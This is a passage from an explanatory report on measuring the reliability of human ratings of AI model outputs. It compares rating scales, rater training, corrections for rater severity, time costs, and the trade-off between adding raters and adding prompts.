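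The oral cancer study is a better test of the task's effect, because the same three reviewers used the same five-point scale to rate different qualities. The average of their three ratings had a published reliability of 0.959 for accuracy, 0.968 for comprehensiveness and 0.737 for clarity. The Spearman-Brown formula gives reliabilities of about 0.89, 0.91 and 0.48 for a single rating. Since the scale was the same, something about the question or the answers made clarity harder to rate reliably. Perhaps nearly all the answers were clear, which left few real differences to detect, or perhaps the reviewers had different ideas of clarity.

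Raters of model answers can agree closely. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, two specialists rated 180 answers about sexually transmitted infections. The reliability of a single rating ranged from 0.79 for accuracy to 0.95 for whether a reader could act on the advice. Li and colleagues also describe their human raters as reliable on open-ended chatbot questions.

A scale with few categories can be enough when the task is narrow. In *SurveyReview* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators turned written peer reviews into scores of −2, −1, 1 or 2, and alpha was 0.74. About 91% of the scores were −1 or 1, so the annotators were mostly choosing between two options. They were also recording a reviewer's opinion instead of forming their own, so their taste had less influence on the scores.

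### Splitting the variance of a rating

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for dividing the variation in scores among its sources. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to use it when language models rate texts, and the same algebra works for people. A rating of one answer by one person can be written as:

rating = overall average + answer + severity + disagreement + rounding

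The answer term is how much better or worse than average raters in general consider an answer. Severity is how harsh or generous a person is with all answers. Disagreement is what remains of that person's judgement of a particular answer after accounting for the other two. It can arise because they care more about accuracy than tone, for example, or because their attention lapsed. A team can separate lasting preferences from lapses only by having the same people rate some answers twice.

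Suppose that, measured in steps of a five-point scale, the variances are 0.40 for answers, 0.20 for severity and 0.40 for disagreement. Rounding adds a variance of 0.083 on a five-point scale and 0.037 on a seven-point scale, as it did for the video panels.

| Source | Variance | Share, five points | Share, seven points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.40 | 36.9% | 38.6% |
| Severity | 0.20 | 18.5% | 19.3% |
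| Disagreement | 0.40 | 36.9% | 38.6% |
| Rounding | 0.083 or 0.037 | 7.7% | 3.6% |

The share of variance due to the answer is the reliability of a single rating when a different person rates each answer. It rises from 0.37 on the five-point scale to 0.39 on the seven-point scale. Rater severity and disagreement between raters together account for more than half of the variance on both scales, and switching to seven points does not change their shares.

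If the same person rates every answer, severity cancels out, and reliability on five points rises to 0.40/0.883, or 0.45. The tutorial calls error that excludes severity "relative" and error that includes it "absolute." The example's figures are close to those for the overall similarity ratings in the study by Qiu and colleagues, where alpha, which includes severity as error, was 0.37 and the correlation between raters, which excludes it, was 0.47. Any two raters had only about ten pairs in common, so the gap between those figures is only a rough estimate of the effect of severity.

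Studies differ widely in how much of the disagreement comes from one rater being harsher than another. In *PsychAgent* (2026), two people rated the output of a counselling model, and their average scores differed by only about 0.02 points. Yet their quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.546 to 0.675 across the qualities they rated. Since neither was much harsher overall, they must have disagreed about particular responses. Many scores were also near the top of the scale, which makes real differences harder to detect.

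Raters can differ greatly in severity even when their scores correlate about equally well with human scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured differences in severity among language models that scored essays from 0 to 1000. These differences accounted for 16.7% of the total variance, and the harshest and most generous models were 219 points apart on average. Yet every model's correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team that checked only correlations would have thought the models nearly interchangeable.

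### What each remedy changes

We can use the variances in the example to compare remedies for disagreement. To calculate the figure for definitions and training, we assume, only for illustration, that they reduce the variances from severity and disagreement by a quarter each.

| Change | What it reduces | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| None: one five-point rating, different rater for each answer | – | 0.37 |
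| Seven points | Rounding | 0.39 |
| Definitions and training | Severity and disagreement | 0.43 |
| Same rater for all answers, or perfect correction for severity | Severity | 0.45 |
| Two raters per answer, different for each answer | All three errors | 0.54 |
| Same three raters for all answers | All three errors | 0.71 |

Seven points removes 0.046 from the error variance. Better instructions would do as much if they reduced disagreement by 12%.

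Defining each score leaves raters less room to interpret the scale differently. If 4 means "correct, with one minor omission", a harsh rater and a generous one are more likely to choose it for the same answer. But the definitions have to cover every case. In the headache study, an answer that was more than 75% irrational got a 1 for reasoning, and one that was more than 75% rational got a 4. A 3 meant about equally rational and irrational, so no score clearly fit an answer that was 65% rational.

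Training lets raters discover where they apply the definitions differently. For *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, three medical experts attended a training session and received a manual with examples. All three then rated the same 120 answers in random order, without knowing which model had written them. Without ratings from before the training, we can't tell how much it helped. Mei and colleagues spent three weeks training the people who coded papers for their survey, with two rounds of practice and individual feedback. Even then, agreement on yes-or-no questions was 81%, with a kappa of 0.51.

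Experience with rating does not replace training. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019), people who had never rated dialogue system output agreed with each other more than people who had. Giving raters examples to compare may help more than experience. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk* (2021) found that online workers could not tell model-written stories from human-written ones when rating the two kinds separately, but their ratings improved when they saw both together.

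Teams sometimes remove disagreement after collecting ratings, which is riskier. Son and colleagues dropped every answer on which two raters differed by more than one point. This removes some careless ratings, but also answers that careful people judge differently, so the remaining data look more reliable than new ratings would be.

**Using the same raters for all systems** matters most when a team compares models. Suppose three people rate 200 answers from one model and three others rate 200 from another. With the variances above, differences in the raters' severity alone would give the gap between two equally good models' average scores a standard deviation of 0.37 points. Collecting more answers wouldn't reduce that figure. Random rounding errors would contribute less than 0.02. If the same people rate both models, severity cancels out, although a rater who likes one model's style will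 still favour it.

When no one can rate everything, the team can instead correct for severity, most simply by subtracting each rater's average score from that person's ratings. This works if the team assigns answers to raters at random and each person rates enough of them. With 30 answers each, the correction replaces a severity variance of 0.20 with an error variance of about 0.03. With only four answers each, it would add as much error as it removed.

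A Rasch model is a more elaborate correction that estimates each rater's severity and each text's level together. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used one on ratings of hate speech and added a term for each combination of rater and question, because a rater can be harsh on one question and lenient on another. Severity can also depend on the quality of the text. An exploratory analysis in *LLM Judges as Raters* found that models' severity varied between better and worse essays, and subtracting a single number from each rater's scores can't correct that.

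**Adding raters** reduces every kind of error in the example, including disagreement that remains after training. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, averaging three ratings of overall similarity raises reliability from 0.37 to 0.64, and a fourth rater would raise it to about 0.70. Averaging does not remove a preference that all the raters share, such as a liking for long answers.

A team scoring a whole model can also add prompts. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of student essays, found a reliability of 0.81 when two people scored two writing tasks per student. With only one human rater, students had to write at least four essays of each type to reach the study's target. Chatbot answers are much easier to collect than student essays, so for a team comparing models, the main burden of adding prompts is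 the time raters spend reading.

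## What a shorter scale saves in time

Preston and Colman's respondents felt that five-point scales were only slightly quicker to use than seven-point scales. A team with a fixed number of paid hours needs to know how many seconds the two extra options actually add to each rating. It can then compare the gain in reliability with the number of extra ratings it could collect in that time.

### Seconds per rating

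The most useful measurement comes from *The Agony of Choice* (Egloff, Müssig and Kubiak, 2021), in which 540 people filled in two psychological questionnaires with different numbers of options. Going from two options to eleven added 1.7 seconds per item and did not affect validity. If each of the nine extra options adds the same amount, going from five options to seven adds about 0.4 seconds per item. This figure is an interpolation, and the true difference could be smaller if most of the extra time comes from the longest scales, or if yes-or-no questions are unusually quick.

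The Japanese video tests, in which people rated videos rather than themselves, show a similar difference. Rating with eleven levels took two seconds longer than with five, or about 0.7 seconds for every two extra levels, though the times are rounded to whole seconds.

Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014) found a much larger difference in a survey of American adults, reported in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*. They randomly assigned people to different scales for 15 questions about their feelings on the previous day. Each question took about 8 seconds with two options, 8 with five and 17 with seven. Going from two options to five added almost no time, so the number of options probably doesn't explain the extra nine seconds. The wording of the questions also differed. On the five-point scale, people read "Yesterday, did you feel happy?" and chose from five phrases. On the seven-point scale,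 they rated each feeling from 0 to 6, with phrases only at the ends.

The seven-point questions took longer to answer but weren't more reliable either. When people answered again at least two weeks later, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.50 on average with five points and 0.45 with seven. The correlation was higher with five points for 12 of the 15 feelings. Kapteyn and colleagues still favour seven points, because answers on that scale fell into two groups, positive and negative feelings, while answers on the shorter scales fell into three.

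Experiments with sliders and lines also suggest that the way people enter an answer affects speed more than the number of positions does:

- Funke (2016), in *A Web Experiment Showing Negative Effects of Slider Scales*, found that sliders took longer than ordinary buttons and that fewer people completed the survey, especially on phones.
- Funke and Reips found that a line with 250 positions took no longer than a five-point scale, although people adjusted their answers more often on the line.
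- Haslbeck, Jover Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment*, had 119 students report their moods on their phones up to six times a day for two weeks. Those who used a line and those who used seven points took about the same time.

Sliders can also distort answers. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers Brucks and Levav found that people began answering sooner with a slider than with buttons but finished at about the same time, and their answers stayed closer to the slider's starting position. A team that replaces buttons with a slider to save time could therefore save no time and lower all its scores.

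### The break-even time

To compare the two scales, we can convert the reliability gained from seven points into a number of raters. If R is the reliability of an average of m ratings and r that of a single rating, the Spearman-Brown formula can be rewritten as:

R / (1 − R) = m × r / (1 − r)

The left-hand side is the ratio of true variance to error variance in the average. Each rating adds r/(1 − r) to it, so this quantity shows how much one rating is worth. The calculation then has four steps:

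1. Suppose two raters' judgements correlate at 0.50 before rounding. Rounding lowers the correlation to 0.460 with five points and 0.478 with seven.
2. A rating is then worth 0.460/0.540 = 0.852 with five points and 0.478/0.522 = 0.916 with seven.
3. The ratio is 1.075, so 100 seven-point ratings are worth between 107 and 108 five-point ratings.
4. If a five-point rating takes T seconds, including reading, a seven-point rating takes T + 0.4. The scales give equal value for time when 0.4/T = 0.075, which makes T about 5 seconds.

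Seven points give more reliability per hour than five only when a judgement takes longer than the break-even time. That time is approximate. If raters round in the same direction, the gain could fall to 5.6% and the break-even time could rise to 7 seconds. Alternatively, using the 0.7-second saving from the video tests instead of 0.4 seconds would raise it to about 9 seconds. A reasonable range is therefore five to ten seconds.

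Most ratings of model outputs take longer than that. Rating how well a caption describes an image is one of the quickest tasks, and it took about 10 seconds in a small study, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), trained raters took an average of 56 to 57 seconds to read a conversation and choose between two chatbot responses.

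If each rating takes 60 seconds, the extra 0.4 seconds for a seven-point scale adds less than 1%. Three people rating 600 answers each would take 30 hours in total. Using seven points would add 12 minutes, while getting the same improvement from extra five-point ratings would take more than two hours.

If raters answer several questions about each text, the time per rating is the total time divided by the number of questions. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people took a median of 5.2 minutes to read two 450-word stories and rate them on six qualities, or 52 seconds per quality. But if a rater reads a short answer for 30 seconds and then spends three seconds on each of ten questions, each rating takes only six seconds, and the two scales are about equally efficient.

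### If the gain is smaller or larger

The calculation so far assumes that seven points reduce rounding and change nothing else. Other evidence points to different gains:

- **No gain.** In the height studies, offering more options did not noticeably improve the correlation with people's real height. If that is also true of chatbot ratings, the extra time buys nothing. The result would be the same if raters used seven points slightly less consistently, enough to cancel the reduction in rounding.
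- **Mostly good answers.** In the earlier example where the average answer deserved 90 out of 100, the correlation between raters was 0.37 with five points and 0.41 with seven. That makes a seven-point rating worth about 18% more.
- **A gain as large as the Taiwanese pupils'.** The average reliability of a single item in their test rose from 0.21 to 0.29, which makes a seven-point answer worth about 55% more.

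The table shows how much more or less seven-point ratings are worth than the five-point ratings a team could collect in the same time.

| Time per five-point rating | No gain | Rounding only | Mostly good answers | Gain as large as the pupils' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | −17% | −10% | −2% | +29% |
| 5 seconds | −7% | 0% | +9% | +44% |
| 10 seconds | −4% | +3% | +13% | +49% |
| 60 seconds | −1% | +7% | +17% | +54% |

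If seven points bring no gain in reliability, five points are better however long a judgement takes, but the difference is less than 1% for a one-minute judgement. If the gain is as large as it was for the pupils, seven points are better for judgements that take longer than about 0.7 seconds, which includes practically every rating.

Rounding alone is the most plausible assumption for chatbot answers. It fits the medical teachers' ratings of films. Practice may have inflated the pupils' gain, and the height studies could have missed a small gain. A team therefore risks very little by using seven points for slow judgements, but five points are better for judgements that take two or three seconds, unless nearly all the answers are good.

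These figures don't cover the possibility that seven points make ratings worse, as they may have in the European Social Survey. In that case, five points would be better even if they saved no time.

Yes-or-no questions, which INPSY suggests for questionnaires, would save even more time. For single ratings, however, rounding to two categories loses too much information. It lowers a correlation of 0.50 to 0.33, so one five-point rating is worth about 1.7 yes-or-no ratings. By the same interpolation, a yes-or-no rating saves only about 0.6 seconds, so it would be more efficient only if a five-point rating took less than about 1.4 seconds.

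### Larger savings

Other choices affect a team's rating time far more than the length of the scale. Suppose raters read 240 words a minute and take 5 seconds to answer a five-point question or 5.4 seconds to answer a seven-point one. The team starts with 200-word model outputs and asks three seven-point questions about each.

| Change | Time per answer | Extra answers in the same hours |
|---|---|---|
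| None | 66.2 seconds | – |
| Five points instead of seven | 65.0 seconds | 2% |
| One question instead of three | 55.4 seconds | 19% |
| 100-word answers instead of 200 | 41.2 seconds | 61% |

Asking raters fewer questions covers fewer qualities, but it may make the remaining ratings more reliable, as it did for overall quality in the *RankME* experiment. A team that needs ratings of several qualities could ask different raters about each one, although every rater would have to read the text.

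Shorter texts save the most time but can change the result. If a team selects prompts that call for short answers, it learns little about how a model handles long ones. Choosing whichever answers happen to be short is worse, because one model may give short answers only to easy questions. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026), which looks for the best way to spend a fixed evaluation budget, assumes every item costs the same to evaluate. It acknowledges that this is a strong assumption but warns that accounting for each item's cost could bias the estimates.

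Comparing outputs instead of rating them saves time only when the outputs are quick to take in. In the study by Minni and colleagues, eight people were faster on average, and agreed more, when they chose the better of two image-caption pairs than when they rated each pair. But a rater would need another 50 seconds to read a second 200-word answer, far longer than it takes to pick a number.

Some formats ask people to rate and compare items at once. In *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)*, about 1,750 people used one to place several items on the same line. Reliability was higher than with an ordinary Likert scale, but the questionnaire took 920 seconds instead of 461. A fair comparison would use the extra time to ask twice as many Likert items, which would raise a reliability of 0.80 to 0.89. The slower format has to improve reliability by more than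 that to justify the extra time.

Raters also differ greatly in speed. In the study of stories, the fastest of the seven raters took a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest took 418. The fastest, a professional reader, kept a steady pace and showed no sign of rushing. Hiring such a person could save more time than any change to the form, though the team would still need several raters to avoid relying on one person's taste.

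Adding a second rater raises the reliability of a single answer's five-point score from 0.46 to 0.63 but doubles the rating time. Using seven points instead raises it only to 0.48, but adds less than 1% to the time for a one-minute judgement. A team with time for a second rater also has time for a seven-point scale, so it can do both.

### More raters or more prompts

To find out which of two models is better, a team needs an accurate average difference between their scores, but not an accurate score for every answer. Chance affects that average through the choice of prompts, which may happen to favor one model, and through error in the ratings.

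Suppose each rater scores both models' answers to a prompt, so that the rater's severity cancels out. Let n be the number of prompts and m the number of raters per prompt. Let D be the variance, across prompts, of the true difference between the two answers, and let E be the error variance of one person's rating of that difference. Then:

variance of the average difference = D/n + E/(nm)

If the budget fixes the total number of paired ratings, nm, the second term stays the same however the team divides the work. The first term is smallest when n is as large as possible, which means one rater per prompt.

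For example, take the variances used earlier to compare remedies for disagreement: 0.40 for answers, 0.40 for disagreement, and 0.083 or 0.037 for rounding. If the two models' answers to a prompt vary independently, D is twice 0.40, or 0.80. E is twice 0.483, or 0.966, with five points and twice 0.437, or 0.874, with seven. With a budget of 600 paired ratings, the 95% margins of error, in steps of the five-point scale, are:

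| Design | Five points | Seven points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, three raters each | ±0.147 | ±0.145 |
| 300 prompts, two raters each | ±0.128 | ±0.126 |
| 600 prompts, one rater each | ±0.106 | ±0.104 |

Rating three times as many prompts once each, instead of rating each prompt three times, reduces the margin of error by 28%. Using seven points instead of five reduces it by about 2%. The finer scale helps little because it doesn't reduce the variation between prompts, and rounding is only a small part of the rating error.

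Evidence from machine translation supports using more texts. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had three professional translators mark the errors in each translation, which produced nearly 140,000 scores for short passages. They simulated many smaller studies from these data and checked how often significant differences between systems in one study had the same direction in another. Results were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

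Riley and colleagues also found that results were much more stable when the same person judged every system's translation of a document. For English to German, this roughly doubled the chance that a second study would confirm the first. The raters were experts who marked errors instead of choosing a number, and Riley and colleagues caution that the best design may differ for other tasks or less experienced raters.

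*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used online workers to evaluate explanations of what individual units in a neural network respond to. For most budgets, the expected error was lowest with one or two raters per input, depending on the statistical method.

A study that collects one rating per answer can still use many raters. Suppose that, in addition to the variation already counted, each rater leans towards one model's style, and that these leanings have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If three people share the 600 prompts, the margin of error on the five-point scale grows from ±0.11 to ±0.36. If twenty people share them, it grows to ±0.17. Both designs involve the same number of ratings, so the team gets the smaller margin without extra reading, though it has to train more people.

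The analysis should also account for each person rating many answers. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested this on chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. In one comparison of two simulated models with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when raters' identities were left out of the analysis and 0.045 when they were included. A team that ignores who gave each rating can mistake a few people's tastes for a difference between models.

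When human ratings serve as the answer key, collecting more ratings per item can be better than adding items. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated models that score texts, for example for toxicity. When they measured how far each model's scores were from the average human rating, it was better to spend a fixed budget on more ratings per item, even as many as 100, than on more items.

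An inaccurate answer key can make the worse model look better. Suppose a comment's true average rating is 2.0, one model gives it 2.0 and another gives it 2.3. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the answer key is the average of three people's ratings, it will be closer to 2.3 than to 2.0 about 40% of the time. With 100 people, this falls to about 7%.

Even for this kind of task, the best design depends on the measure. When Homan and colleagues counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items was better. In Pandita and colleagues' tests, the best number of ratings per item ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the dataset and the measure.

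When people rate the chatbot's answers directly, their ratings are the result rather than an answer key, so adding prompts is usually more useful than adding raters for each answer. But a team that needs to judge individual answers, for example to remove bad ones from a training set, needs several raters for each one, because ratings of other answers don't make its score more reliable.
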